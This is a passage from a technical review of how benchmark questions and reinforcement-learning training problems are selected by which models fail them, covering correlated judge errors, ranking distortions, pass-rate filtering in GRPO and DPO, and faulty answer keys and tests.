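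In other cases, flawed answer keys explain only a small part of the shared error. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked 15 small models for rough numerical estimates and found that they tended to err in the same direction on the same questions. An audit flagged 5.5% of the answers in the key, but removing those questions changed the models' average error per question by only about 5%. When Hossain and colleagues reversed up to 10% of their reference labels, the error correlation among their open-weight judges rose only from 0.21 to 0.23.

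Both of these checks used weak models, which make so many real mistakes that a few wrong labels hardly matter. But the three frontier judges are 92% accurate, so wrong labels on just under 5% of the pairs would be enough to produce the whole correlation of 0.56, even if the judges' real mistakes were unrelated. To know how much of the correlation comes from real shared mistakes, someone would have to check the labels on the pairs that all three judges failed.

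Patterns across many models can at least show which benchmark items to check. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* reports that 81% of the items its method flagged were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the others.

### What makes a good filter makes a poor checker

The more failures models share, the better one model's failures measure difficulty for models in general. But shared failures also make one model less useful for checking another, because the checker will tend to miss the same mistakes.

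The results from Hossain and colleagues make it possible to estimate both effects. If r is the correlation between two judges' errors, then:

B's accuracy on A's failures = p_B − r × √(p_A × p_B × (1 − p_B) / (1 − p_A))

With the average accuracies and correlations for their five open-weight and six frontier judges, this gives:

| Judge A | Judge B | B's overall accuracy | B's accuracy on A's failures |
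|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight | Open-weight | 66% | 53% |
| Open-weight | Frontier | 89% | 86% |
| Frontier | Frontier | 89% | 50% |
| Frontier | Open-weight | 66% | 57% |

An open-weight judge would be a poor filter for a frontier model, which would do almost as well on the pairs the judge failed as on all pairs. The open-weight judges scored not far above the 50% expected from guessing, so many of their failures were probably due to chance. Another frontier judge would be a much better filter, since the frontier model's accuracy fell from 89% on all pairs to 50% on the pairs that judge failed.

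The same numbers are discouraging for using one judge to check another. A second frontier judge would catch only half of the first one's errors. The open-weight judge would disagree with slightly more of them, 57%, but it would also wrongly dispute about a third of the frontier judge's correct decisions, compared with about 6% for the second frontier judge. A weak checker that makes different errors can therefore add information, but someone would have to sort through many false alarms.

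Adding more judges doesn't solve the problem. If n judges have an average error correlation of r, they provide about as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent judges. The nine models Kohli tested had an r of 0.39, which makes them equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise that number above 2.6. On the Colombian law questions, a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, lower than the best single model's 90.5%.

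Shared mistakes also bias judges' scores. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark answers from 39 others without seeing the answer key. Every judge gave higher scores to models more similar to itself, even after the team controlled for accuracy, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, which was more accurate. Excluding a judge's own answers is therefore not enough to make it neutral.

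Goel and colleagues found that weak-to-strong training improved the student more when it and its weaker supervisor made less similar mistakes. They tested 12 supervisor-student pairs on 15 tasks. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, but only −0.35 after they allowed for the gap in accuracy between the two models, so much of the raw relationship came from that gap. They did not vary similarity directly, so the cause is uncertain. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect some effect, since a student copies only the errors it can represent. In one of its examples, two groups of supervisors have the same average squared error, 5, but the student ends up with an error of 3 in one case and 6 in the other.

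## Effects on scores, rankings and measured progress

Choosing questions because one model fails them can distort both comparisons between models and measurements of progress. A test made of these questions may rank other models in the wrong order, and the model used to choose them starts with a score at or near zero regardless of its ability.

### The same filter with 18 different models

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, studied the effect on comparisons between models. They ran AFLite on four test sets, once with each of 18 language models as the filter, and then ranked all 18 models on every filtered set. The test sets were MultiNLI, SNLI, and two multiple-choice tests of common sense, Cosmos QA and SocialIQA. The models ranged from the small MiniBERTa to the largest versions of Microsoft's DeBERTa.

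AFLite normally trains its simple classifiers on the same questions it filters. Phang and colleagues trained them only on the training questions, and in each round removed every test question whose answer the classifiers predicted reliably. The first round alone usually removed more than half of the test set. The filter models had learned each task from a small part of the training data, while the ranked models were separate copies trained on nearly all of it. So if a ranked model did badly on questions filtered with the other copy, the cause had to be something the two copies shared.

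Filtering with a stronger model generally left harder questions. On the full MultiNLI test set, most models scored between 80% and 90%. After filtering with the strongest version of DeBERTa, none scored above 45%, while guessing would score 33%. Scores fell less on the two common-sense tests, where most models stayed far above chance.

The weakest models were a partial exception, doing slightly better on three of the four datasets as the filter got stronger. Phang and colleagues suggest that weak models rely on simple rules of thumb, and that a weak filter keeps the questions where those rules give the wrong answer. A stronger filter model gets many of those questions right, so the filter removes them.

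The models' ranking changed from one filter to the next. On the common-sense tests, stronger models still tended to rank higher, but on MultiNLI and SNLI the strongest filters scrambled the ranking. Models did especially badly on sets filtered with their own base model (the general-purpose model that researchers then train for a particular task). Nearly all dropped several places in the ranking, and none rose.

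Phang and colleagues offer a less worrying explanation for the unstable rankings. A strong filter leaves mostly questions that are very hard for every model, so all the scores end up near chance and small differences decide the order. On MultiNLI, the 18 models scored between 60% and 91% before filtering, but between about 35% and 45% after the strongest filters. If 1,000 questions remain, luck can move a score near 40% by 3 points in either direction. Eighteen models spread over 10 points are about 0.6 points apart on average, so some changes in rank are inevitable.

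Noise explains the changes in ranking well, but not the penalty for sharing a base model, because noise would have moved some of the middling models up as well as down.

The filtered sets also contained more items that people disagreed about. Five people had labelled each test item in MultiNLI and SNLI, and the stronger the filter model, the less they agreed on the items that survived. The items removed in the first round had consistently high agreement. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether the surviving items were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled. They think such items could still be useful if researchers collected more labels and tested whether models can predict how people's answers divide, which marking against a single majority label doesn't test.

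Phang and colleagues found a similar pattern in questions that people had written to fool a model. They trained their models on SNLI and MultiNLI and tested them on Adversarial NLI. In the second and third rounds, most models scored about as well as guessing, and only the largest DeBERTa models did better. RoBERTa, the filter model for those rounds, scored clearly below chance because the writers had collected sentences that led it to a particular wrong answer. Phang and colleagues draw no firm conclusion about this method because only two of the 18 models had served as filters for such datasets.

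They don't reject adversarial test sets altogether, but they recommend testing a wide range of models and not using the filter model's own score to measure a set's difficulty.

### When filtering leaves the order alone

Removing easy questions doesn't have to disturb a ranking. *SMART filtering*, which Gupta, Ross and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Improving Model Evaluation using SMART Filtering of Benchmark Datasets*, removes three kinds of question from an existing benchmark:

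- **Easy questions**, which all seven of a group of leading open models answer correctly with more than 80% confidence. A random 10% of these stay in.
- **Probably leaked questions**, which all seven models answer correctly, with the same confidence, after seeing only the answer options.
- **Near-duplicates**, which the method finds by comparing embeddings. It removes half of each group at random.

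Gupta and colleagues applied this to three multiple-choice benchmarks and compared the rankings of 29 models before and after. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

| Benchmark | Questions before | Questions after | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (school science) | 3,530 | 1,097 | 0.951 |
| MMLU (57 academic subjects) | 14,042 | 8,000 | 0.978 |
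| CommonsenseQA | 1,221 | 802 | 0.965 |

Twenty-nine models make 406 pairs, so a tau of 0.951 means that only about ten pairs changed order, even though the filter removed more than two thirds of ARC. Scores fell and spread out. Qwen2-72B dropped from 93.9% to 83.0% on ARC, and Gemma-7B from 73.8% to 53.1%. Qwen2-72B made about 215 mistakes on the full test and about 187 on the filtered one, so the filter mostly removed questions the model got right.

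SMART filtering differs from AFLite mainly in needing seven models to agree. Removing a question that every model solves takes one point from each, which cannot change their order. But if the questions that one model solves are removed, that model and others like it lose more points than the rest.

*AutoformBench* (2026) tests whether models can write advanced mathematics in the proof-checking language Lean. All nine models compared solved the same 129 of its 341 tasks, and none solved any of another 59. Removing those 188 tasks would not change the models' ranking. A tenth model might still fail one of the 129, which is a good reason to keep a sample of easy questions, as SMART filtering does.

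The same results suggest when a single filter model might be safe. In 30 of the 36 pairs of models, the higher-scoring model solved at least 95% of the tasks the other solved. Suppose three models solve 40, 60 and 80 tasks, and each solves everything the weaker ones do. Removing the 60 tasks the middle model solves leaves the strongest model with 20 solved tasks and the other two with none. The remaining tasks can still separate models stronger than the filter, but not weaker ones. Many of the comparisons by Phang and colleagues were between models no stronger than the filter, since their strongest filters were at least as capable as nearly every model they ranked.

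Gupta and colleagues tried but failed to remove questions with wrong answer keys, and they warn that SMART filtering may raise the share of such questions. If 5% of ARC's questions had wrong keys and filtering removed none of them, the share would rise to 16%.

They also report that the filtered scores correlate better with results from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. The improvement was mainly on ARC, where the correlation rose from 0.783 to 0.845. It barely rose on MMLU and fell slightly on CommonsenseQA.

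### A starting score set by the rule

If a test set contains only questions the filter model failed, that model scores zero on it by construction. When a newer model scores 60% on the same set, some of the 60-point gap may not reflect progress.

The earlier example with 1,000 items shows how to divide up such a rise. Model A scored 18% when it retook the items it had failed. Model B, which was equally able but had partly different weaknesses, scored 34% on the same items. If a newer model scores 60% on them, 18 of the 60 points come from luck on the retest. Another 16 could come from switching to a model with different weaknesses, without any gain in ability. That leaves 26 points of real improvement.

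*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes MathArena Apex, a small benchmark built by a team at ETH Zurich and the Bulgarian institute INSAIT. In August 2025 the team searched that year's mathematics competitions for problems that looked too hard for the best models, and gave each one four times to Grok 4, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GLM 4.5. The twelve problems that went unsolved in all 16 attempts became Apex, so these four models started with a score of zero on it. Another 48, which at least one model had failed at least once, became the Apex Shortlist.

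By spring 2026, the best scores were 80% on Apex and 94% on the Shortlist. Luck explains little of the rise on Apex, because a problem that each model solved on a fifth of its attempts would have had only about a 3% chance of going unsolved in 16 attempts.

The size of the rise still depends on the selection. According to the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), the leading models had originally solved about half of the Shortlist. Across all 60 problems, scores rose from roughly 40% to 91%. This comparison is rough, because the first figure describes several models and the second only the best results. But it covers the same period as "from 0% to 80%" and sounds much less sudden.

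The later scores also help check the answer key. A model that averages 80% on 12 problems must have solved at least ten of them at least once, so the key probably has wrong answers for no more than two. The builders had also checked the problems by hand for errors and ambiguities.

*Beyond Benchmarks* argues for platforms that keep testing new models and retire tests that are no longer informative, and it doesn't treat Apex as a permanent benchmark. By the team's own formula, a score of 80% on Apex has a margin of error of about 11 points, so the test can show a large improvement but can't reliably separate two similar models.

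ZeroBench is a set of 100 questions about images that was deliberately made hard so that it could measure future models. It is named for the score of zero that every commercial model initially tested on it received. It also comes with 334 easier sub-questions.

Part of ZeroBench's difficulty comes from combining steps. As *WorldBench* (2026) explains, one question might involve counting chairs, counting letters and multiplying the two numbers. If a question has three independent steps and a model gets each one right 30% of the time, it will answer about 3% of such questions correctly. If it improves to 70% on each step, it will answer about 34% correctly. The main score can therefore stay near zero while the underlying skills improve, and then rise quickly. Scores on the sub-questions would show the earlier improvement.

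New models came out while the team was building *WorldBench*, another set of questions about images, so they tested different questions on different groups of models. A benchmark built this way has no single starting point, because a question that an older group got wrong may be easier than one that a newer group got wrong.

### Humanity's Last Exam since January 2025

The first scores on Humanity's Last Exam make it possible to check how much of its difficulty was specific to the filter models. Phan and colleagues used GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 to screen all questions, and added o1-mini and o1-preview for those without images. They then tested four of these models and four others on the finished set:

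| Model | Used as a filter? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 2.7% |
| Grok 2 | No | 3.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yes | 4.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Yes | 4.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | No | 6.6% |
| o1 | Yes | 8.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (text only) | No | 8.5% |
| o3-mini (text only) | No | 13.4% |

Grok 2 was not used in the filtering and still scored lower than three of the four filter models, so the questions were hard for other models of the time too. DeepSeek-R1, which was roughly as capable as o1, scored only slightly higher.

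o3-mini got 18.6% of the text-only mathematics questions right, compared with 7.4% for o1, but only 5.2% of the humanities questions, compared with 8.8% for o1. It may have been better at mathematics. The filter may also explain the mathematics gap, because it had removed most of the mathematics questions that o1 could solve and had not done the same for o3-mini. The scores alone are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

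Phan and colleagues call the low scores "partially by design" and warn that small changes in scores near zero are not strong evidence of progress. They also thought it plausible that models would pass 50% by the end of 2025.

In the audit by Zhai and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro had reached 40.4% on the original text-only questions by early 2026. That is 27 points higher than o3-mini, the best model in the table. Neither luck on a retest nor a change of model is likely to explain much of the rise. Some of it could come from questions leaking into training data, since the set is public. The organisers keep a private set to check for this.

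### Old failures cited as current limits

Selecting questions because a weaker model fails them forces that model's score to zero, which can make progress look larger than it was. In *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2022), Samuel Bowman warned of the opposite error, where researchers understate progress by citing failures found in old models as if they were limits of current ones.

This mistake is easy to make with failure-selected sets, because they become known partly for their low scores. By spring 2026 the best score on Apex had reached 80%, so anyone who still described it as a set of problems that AI cannot solve would have been repeating a result from August 2025. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* avoids the error by saying that the problems had defeated the leading models *of the time*. But the abstract of the paper on Humanity's Last Exam says, without giving a date, that state-of-the-art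 models show low accuracy, and people will go on quoting that sentence for years.

Underclaiming can happen with a current model too. If a model scores 45% on a filtered version of MultiNLI, someone could easily conclude that it fails at more than half of all problems of this kind, yet it may get 90% of the unfiltered problems right. The filtered score measures how the model does on problems another model found hard, not how often such problems come up.

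### What a safety threshold would inherit

Phan and colleagues hope that their benchmark will help policymakers as well as scientists. Some AI companies have safety policies that require stronger safeguards once a model reaches a certain capability level. If a policy defined that level as a score on a failure-selected set, the errors in the set would affect when the safeguards took effect.

A low threshold could trigger too early. If a company had set the threshold at 10% on Humanity's Last Exam because its current model scored near zero, o3-mini would have crossed it and o1 would not. Part of that difference may be because o1 was used to filter the exam's questions.

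Most of the other errors would delay the safeguards. A company that takes old failures as evidence that models can't do something may not test its new model at all. If a company filters questions with its own model, its next model may score too low because the two share weaknesses. Wrong answer keys can also put a high threshold out of reach. If the threshold is 90% and 15% of the keys are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly will score only about 85%.

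A filter that preserves rankings can still change which models pass a threshold, because a threshold depends on the score itself. Gupta and colleagues list ARC scores for 11 models. Nine score above 80% on the full test, but only three do on the filtered version, although the two rankings are almost the same. *Beyond Benchmarks* argues more generally that a noisy measure can still rank models correctly, but that claims about a model's absolute performance need an accurate one.

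A company could reduce these errors by rerunning the filter models when it sets the threshold and by also testing each new model on a random sample of unfiltered questions. It would need to reset the threshold whenever the questions changed, because a model that scores 80% on the new set may be very different from one that scored 80% on the old set.

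## Choosing training problems by a model's pass rate

A benchmark builder who filters by failure wants problems that current models can't solve. But a model may learn nothing from training on a problem it never solves, so many trainers drop those problems, along with the ones their model always solves.

### Why a group needs both right and wrong answers

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. *Kimi k1.5* (Kimi Team, 2025) presents this as a way around the limited supply of text for ordinary training, since the model learns by exploring. Mathematics and programming suit the method because a program can check the answer.

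A widely used version, *Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO), has the model answer the same problem several times and compares each answer with the average of its group. In the simplest form, a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and:

advantage = reward − average reward of the group

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. If one answer in a group of eight is right, the average score is 0.125, so the right answer gets +0.875 and each wrong one gets −0.125. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to training. *Magistral* (2025), the report on the French company Mistral's first reasoning models, describes removing such groups from the training batches.

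Let p be the model's pass rate on a problem and G the size of the group. The chance that all the answers are right is p^G, and the chance that all are wrong is (1 − p)^G, so:

chance of a useful group = 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

| Pass rate | Groups of 8 | Groups of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 28% |
| 5% | 34% | 81% |
| 20% | 83% | over 99% |
| 50% | 99% | over 99% |
| 95% | 34% | 81% |

Larger groups take more compute but make many hard problems usable for training, though no group size helps with a problem the model can't solve at all.

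The formula gives the same result for problems with pass rates of 5% and 95%, but they soon differ in usefulness as the model improves. The pass rate on the harder problem rises towards 50%, where nearly every group is useful, while the pass rate on the easier one rises towards 100%, where the model no longer learns from it.

### The range that trainers keep

According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), many developers keep only problems that their starting model solves 20% to 80% of the time. *Nanbeige4-3B Technical Report* (2025) describes a wider range, strictly between 10% and 90% over 16 attempts, which means two to 14 successes. *VeriGraph* (2026), on training agents to analyse data, uses eight attempts and keeps pass rates from 0.1 to 0.8, or one to six successes. In the notation used earlier:

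keep x if a ≤ p_w(x) ≤ b

The upper limit b serves the same purpose as the threshold t in a one-sided filter. The lower limit a requires the filter model to match the answer key at least occasionally, so it removes many questions with wrong keys as well as questions that are too hard.

Eight attempts give only a rough estimate of a model's pass rate. Under VeriGraph's rule, a problem that the model solves 5% of the time has a 34% chance of being kept, while one that it solves 95% of the time has a 6% chance.

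The filter model is often the target model before reinforcement learning begins. For *Falcon-H1R* (2026), the developers had the model they were about to train attempt each problem eight times. The filter then matches the target at the start of training, but the target soon improves, so the Nanbeige developers measured pass rates again before each stage of training. *Efficient Agentic Reasoning Through Self-Regulated Simulative Planning* (2026) describes filtering part of the data during training, using saved copies of the model.

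Old pass rates become outdated. The method in *Train at Moving Edge* (2026) first picks problems using the model's past results, then checks them against the current model. Most of the problems that this check rejected were relatively easy, presumably because the model had improved since it last attempted them.

### How s1, LIMO and Magistral chose their problems

Two well-known projects from early 2025 used failure selection without reinforcement learning. They trained a model to imitate worked solutions, so the argument about groups doesn't apply to them. They chose hard problems because these require long, careful reasoning, which the model could learn to copy.

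Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, started with 59,029 questions and had Google's Gemini write a solution to each. After removing badly formatted questions, they dropped every question that either of two Qwen2.5 models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, could solve. They used two models so that an easy question would be less likely to stay in just because one model happened to get it wrong. This left 24,496 questions, from which they drew most of a final set of 1,000, spread across subjects and weighted towards long solutions. They then trained the larger Qwen model on this set.

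The grader accepted the answers in only 53.6% of the final 1,000 solutions. Muennighoff and colleagues kept the rest because they cared more about the reasoning than the result. Errors in the answer key also mattered less than usual, because the team used the key to select questions and not to reward answers. A wrong key could let in an easy question. The model could still learn a wrong answer, but from a wrong Gemini solution rather than from the key.

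Training on the selected questions still raised the model's score on the 2024 AIME, a contest for strong high-school students, from 26.7% to 50.0%. Training on 1,000 random questions raised it to 36.7%, and training on the full 59,000 raised it to 53.3%. The test has 30 problems, so the gap between the random and selected questions is only four problems. The random set also wasn't balanced across subjects, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the failure filter contributed.

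In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) started with tens of millions of mathematics problems. They first removed those that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model specialised in mathematics could solve in a few attempts. They then ran much stronger reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, and kept only the problems on which these models also had low success rates. After balancing the topics, they had 817 problems.

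Applying two filters in the same direction is risky because a stronger filter model leaves a higher proportion of wrong keys, as the formula for the flawed share predicts. Ye and colleagues had a safeguard, since they collected solutions from people and models and kept only those with a correct final answer. This works like the second condition of a two-sided filter, because a problem needs at least one solution that reaches the answer in the key.

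To test whether difficulty helps, Ye and colleagues trained the same model separately on three sets of 500 problems: one from the easier levels of a collection called MATH, one from its harder levels, and one from past AIME contests. The model trained on contest problems did best, scoring 51.5% on the 2024 AIME. Familiarity with the format may have helped it on that test, but it also did best on a test drawn from MATH. The MATH levels reflected human judgement rather than model failures, so the experiment supports training on hard problems but doesn't show that a filter model is a good way to find them.

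Magistral used reinforcement learning and a more careful filter. Mistral started with 699,000 mathematics problems and kept 501,000 whose answers a program could check. The rest of the process had four steps:

1. Have an older model, Mistral Large 2, attempt each problem 16 times. Remove the problems that it never solved and those that it solved most of the time.
2. Train a 24-billion-parameter model on what remains, and use this model only as a grader.
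3. Go back to the full original set and have the new model attempt each problem 16 times. Again remove the easiest problems and those it never solved.
4. Remove problems where most of the 16 answers agree with one another but contradict the key.

This left 38,000 problems, about 8% of those a program could check. Mistral went back to the full set because it expected that the older model had rejected many sound but difficult problems as unsolvable.

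### What a weaker filter discards and what it keeps

The Rasch model, which puts ability and difficulty on one scale, can be used to roughly estimate how much a weak filter can lose. Suppose the filter model has ability 0, the target model has ability 3, and the trainer drops every problem that the filter model fails 16 times in a row.

| Difficulty | Filter's pass rate | Chance of 16 straight failures | Target's pass rate | Chance of a useful group of 8 |
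|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | under 1% | 95% | 32% |
| 1.5 | 18% | 4% | 82% | 80% |
| 3 | 5% | 46% | 50% | 99% |
| 4 | 2% | 75% | 27% | 92% |

The filter discards nearly half of the problems of difficulty 3, which suit the target best. It keeps almost all problems of difficulty 0, which score as ideal, but about two thirds of the target's groups on them will provide no training signal. The same table applies to a single model that has improved by three units since someone last measured its pass rates.

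When there is no lower limit on pass rate, as in s1, a weak model used as a filter discards no hard problems. It errs only by keeping problems it should discard, including those it fails because of its own blind spots but the target model solves easily, and those with wrong answer keys.

Comparing a weak model with a strong one helps with both errors. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) measures both models' pass rates on each problem. The team considered the data and grading less reliable for science questions, so it kept only those on which the strong model's pass rate was at least 50 percentage points higher than the weak model's. A wrong answer key would rarely produce such a gap, because the strong model would have to match the wrong answer much more often than the weak one. However, the rule also removes valid problems that both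 models fail.

### Whether the hardest problems teach the most

The formula suggests training on problems of middling difficulty, but Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025), in *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, got their best results from the hardest ones. They measured each model's own pass rate before training, with five attempts per problem on GSM8K, the set of grade-school word problems. They then trained the model with GRPO on a tenth of the problems, chosen in different ways. These are the gains in test accuracy on GSM8K, in percentage points:

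| Model | Easiest tenth | Random tenth | Hardest tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 3.5 | 29.5 | 34.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 8.3 | 34.9 | 39.4 |
| Phi-4 | 14.9 | 36.2 | 37.3 |

Choosing the hardest problems gained only one to five points over choosing at random, so the large gap between the hardest and the easiest mostly shows how little the model learns from the easy ones. The gain over random selection was larger on a second task, keeping track of objects as people swap them, but a tenth of that task's training set was only about 12 problems.

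Pikus and colleagues explain the result by the number of useful groups, which contain both right and wrong answers. With Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, 34% of training steps on the hardest problems had this mixture, compared with 4% on the easiest. Across all models and selection methods, the share of steps with a mixture accounted for about two thirds of the variation in improvement.

The hardest tenth probably consisted of problems that the model had failed all five times, since more than a third of the problems in a related experiment had at most one success. A rule that set a minimum pass rate would have discarded them. But a problem that a model solves 10% of the time has a 59% chance of going unsolved in five attempts, so the model could have solved many of these problems with more attempts. GSM8K was also a favorable dataset for testing the idea. Vendrow and colleagues found in their audit that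 models usually match its answer keys even when the keys are flawed.

Pikus and colleagues also report that Qwen3-4B's score on the 2025 AIME improved only when the model was trained on the hardest problems, rising from 33.3% to 40.0%. That set has 15 questions, so the improvement is one more correct answer, which is weak evidence.

*Aligning Thoughts with Answers* (2026) found the opposite in a visual task, where a model has to locate the object in an image that fits a person's intention. Training only on examples that the starting model had failed lowered its precision from 61.7% to 60.8%, while training on a random sample raised it to 64.5%. The final method excluded examples that the model got wrong on every attempt. Pikus and colleagues also measured difficulty with the model being trained, so the choice of model for that measurement can't explain why the results differ. A more likely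 explanation is that the model could learn to solve fewer of the failed examples in the visual task, or that more of them had faulty labels.

Hard examples can do more harm when training doesn't rely on groups. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, studied direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected. To measure difficulty, they trained copies of the model on half of the pairs and checked which preferences the copies still got wrong in the other half. Across four models and two datasets, training on only the easiest 50% or 60% of the pairs gave better results than training on all of them.

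The two training methods treat an impossible example in opposite ways. In GRPO, a problem the model never solves has no effect. In DPO, the size of the correction depends on a margin, which measures how far the model has moved towards the preferred response and away from the rejected one:

size of the correction ∝ 1 / (1 + exp(margin))

A pair the model gets badly wrong, with a margin of −2, has a weight of 0.88, compared with 0.12 for a pair it gets comfortably right, with a margin of +2. The pairs that a model can't learn to judge therefore continue to have the most influence on its training.

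Gao and colleagues tested whether these pairs were mislabeled. They reversed the labels on the hardest 40%, and performance did not recover. This rules out most of those labels being wrong, but not a smaller share such as a quarter, because reversing all of them would then have introduced more errors than it fixed. They also tried reversing only the labels that conflicted with a separate scoring model's ratings. This raised the length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 15.1% to 15.4% for one model and from 18.2% to 19.1% for another, while dropping the hard half of the pairs raised it to 27.1% and 24.9%. Wrong labels therefore seem to be a small part of the problem, unless the scoring model missed most of them.

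Larger models could learn from more of the hard pairs. The best share of the data to train on rose from 64% for a 3-billion-parameter model to 81% for a 14-billion-parameter model.

*Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains* (Erfanian, Troncoso and colleagues, 2026) studied small models that fill gaps in code. Frontier models wrote a plausible but wrong completion for each gap, and three other models judged whether it was correct. The share of judges fooled is the *fool rate*. Erfanian and colleagues then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the correct completions, using 5,000 examples from each level of fool rate. The model filled 32.7% of the test gaps exactly after training on the easy examples (low fool rate), 37.4% after the medium ones and 37.7% after the hard ones (high fool rate).

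This is weak evidence for choosing hard examples. All three scores are below the 42.8% the model scored before any training, so the harder examples only did less harm. With about 16,600 examples per level, the three scores were within a point of each other. In another part of the study, 5,000 examples chosen without regard to fool rate gave a score of only 18.7%. If two sets of the same size can differ by 14 points or more for other reasons, a five-point difference may not come from difficulty. The fool rate also measures how convincing the wrong completion is, which the model never saw in training.

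The four studies differ in both training method and judge:

| Study | Training method | Who judged difficulty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pikus and colleagues | GRPO | The target model | Hardest tenth did best |
| *Aligning Thoughts with Answers* | Reinforcement learning | The target model | Failed examples did worse than a random sample |
| Gao and colleagues | DPO | Copies of the target model, trained on half of the data | Hardest pairs did harm |
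| Erfanian and colleagues | Imitation | Three other models | Rose from easy to medium, then levelled off |

Results are mixed when a model judges which problems are difficult for itself, so filtering with the target model doesn't guarantee that the problems it fails are useful for training. The training method matters more, because including problems that might be too hard wastes computing time at worst with GRPO, but can make the model worse with DPO.

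### Whether a small model can rank difficulty for a larger one

Measuring pass rates with a large model is expensive, so trainers would like a small model to do it. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Superfiltering*, tested whether GPT-2, a model from 2019 with 124 million parameters, could choose training data for LLaMA2-7B, which is more than 50 times larger. The data consisted of instructions and example responses with no answer key, so Li and colleagues measured difficulty with *perplexity*, which is high when a model gives a text a low probability:

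difficulty = perplexity of the response given the instruction / perplexity of the response alone

A value near 1 means that seeing the instruction hardly helps the model to predict the response.

On three datasets, difficulty rankings by LLaMA2-7B and the smallest version of GPT-2 had correlations between 0.68 and 0.80, but the models agreed less on which examples were hardest. Their top 5% picks overlapped by 24% to 42%, where chance would give 5%, and their top 15% picks overlapped by 49% to 61%. A bigger filter model did not always agree more with LLaMA2-7B. On one dataset, a version of GPT-2 with 12 times as many parameters shared 18% of its top 5% with LLaMA2-7B, compared with 24% for the smallest version.

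LLaMA2-7B did better after training on 5% of one dataset than on all of it, whether GPT-2 or LLaMA2-7B itself selected the 5%. The two selections shared only about a quarter of their examples, so the exact choice of difficult examples may not matter much.

These results support using a small model to sort data roughly. They give weaker support for failure selection, which uses only the top of the ranking, where the models agreed least. Perplexity also differs from pass rate, since a model can predict the wording of a response without being able to solve the problem.

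Gao and colleagues made a more direct comparison, using preference pairs. A 7-billion-parameter model benefited from a 3-billion-parameter model's ranking of the pairs, but slightly less than from its own. These two models were much closer in size than those in *Superfiltering*, so a tiny filter model might have done worse.

### What a wrong reward teaches

In GRPO, a wrong answer key can train a model to make the key's mistake more often. If one answer in eight matches the wrong key, that answer gets an advantage of +0.875 and the seven correct ones get −0.125 each. If the model always gives the true answer, the grader marks the whole group wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

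A lower limit on the pass rate therefore removes wrong answer keys that the model never matches, which are harmless, but keeps the harmful ones that it occasionally matches. Magistral's rule about majority answers targets the harmful ones. For example, an ordinary filter would keep a problem where three of the model's answers match the key and ten identical answers contradict it, but Mistral's rule removes it.

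The majority answer can also be wrong. If a model gives the same wrong answer most of the time and the right one occasionally, GRPO could correct the error, but the majority rule discards the problem.

Guessing can also make a problem look more useful than it is. A model that knows nothing about a yes-or-no question will be right half the time, and the formula then gives a 99% chance of a useful group, the highest possible. With four options, the chance is still 90%. But the model learns to repeat whatever reasoning came before a lucky guess. Mistral rewrote its multiple-choice problems to remove the options. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) required that the expected answer be impossible to guess from the prompt alone.

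Tests for code and other practical tasks can reject correct solutions or give incomplete work full reward. The pylint task from SWE-bench Verified, for example, has a test that requires a function name the instructions never mention, which rewards models for guessing the name. The Beam developers removed tasks whose checker required something unstated, and tasks that a model could pass without changing anything. They also had a model read the task, the grading rules and an example attempt to look for vague or contradictory requirements. These checks find faults that pass rates can't reveal, since a task with a bad test may still have a pass rate of 50%.

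*Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) describes repairing test suites by removing machine-generated tests on which too many known correct solutions failed or ran out of time. Removing these overly strict tests may also let bad programs pass. Strictly filtering out whole problems gives cleaner rewards but may leave too few problems to train on. The team therefore limited how many tests each filter could remove from a problem.

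When preparing Magistral's training problems, Mistral tried to correct faulty tests instead of only removing them. It ran the available solutions to each programming problem on all of that problem's tests and discarded tests on which the solutions disagreed too much. If the solutions agreed but none matched the expected output, Mistral assumed the test was wrong and replaced that output with the most common result.

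## Whether training on easy problems carries over to hard ones

All the training methods above require correct answers, or at least good examples, which people may be unable to supply for the hardest tasks. Hase and colleagues note that even people who have a physics PhD, or are studying for one, can get as many as 40% of specialised physics problems wrong. If people can label only the easier tasks correctly, a model has to learn from those and apply what it learned to the harder ones.

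Early experiments gave encouraging results, but a larger one from November 2025 gave discouraging ones. One important difference, though not the only one, is that the early experiments relied mostly on human ideas of what is hard, while the later one based difficulty on how models performed.

### Easy and hard as people see them

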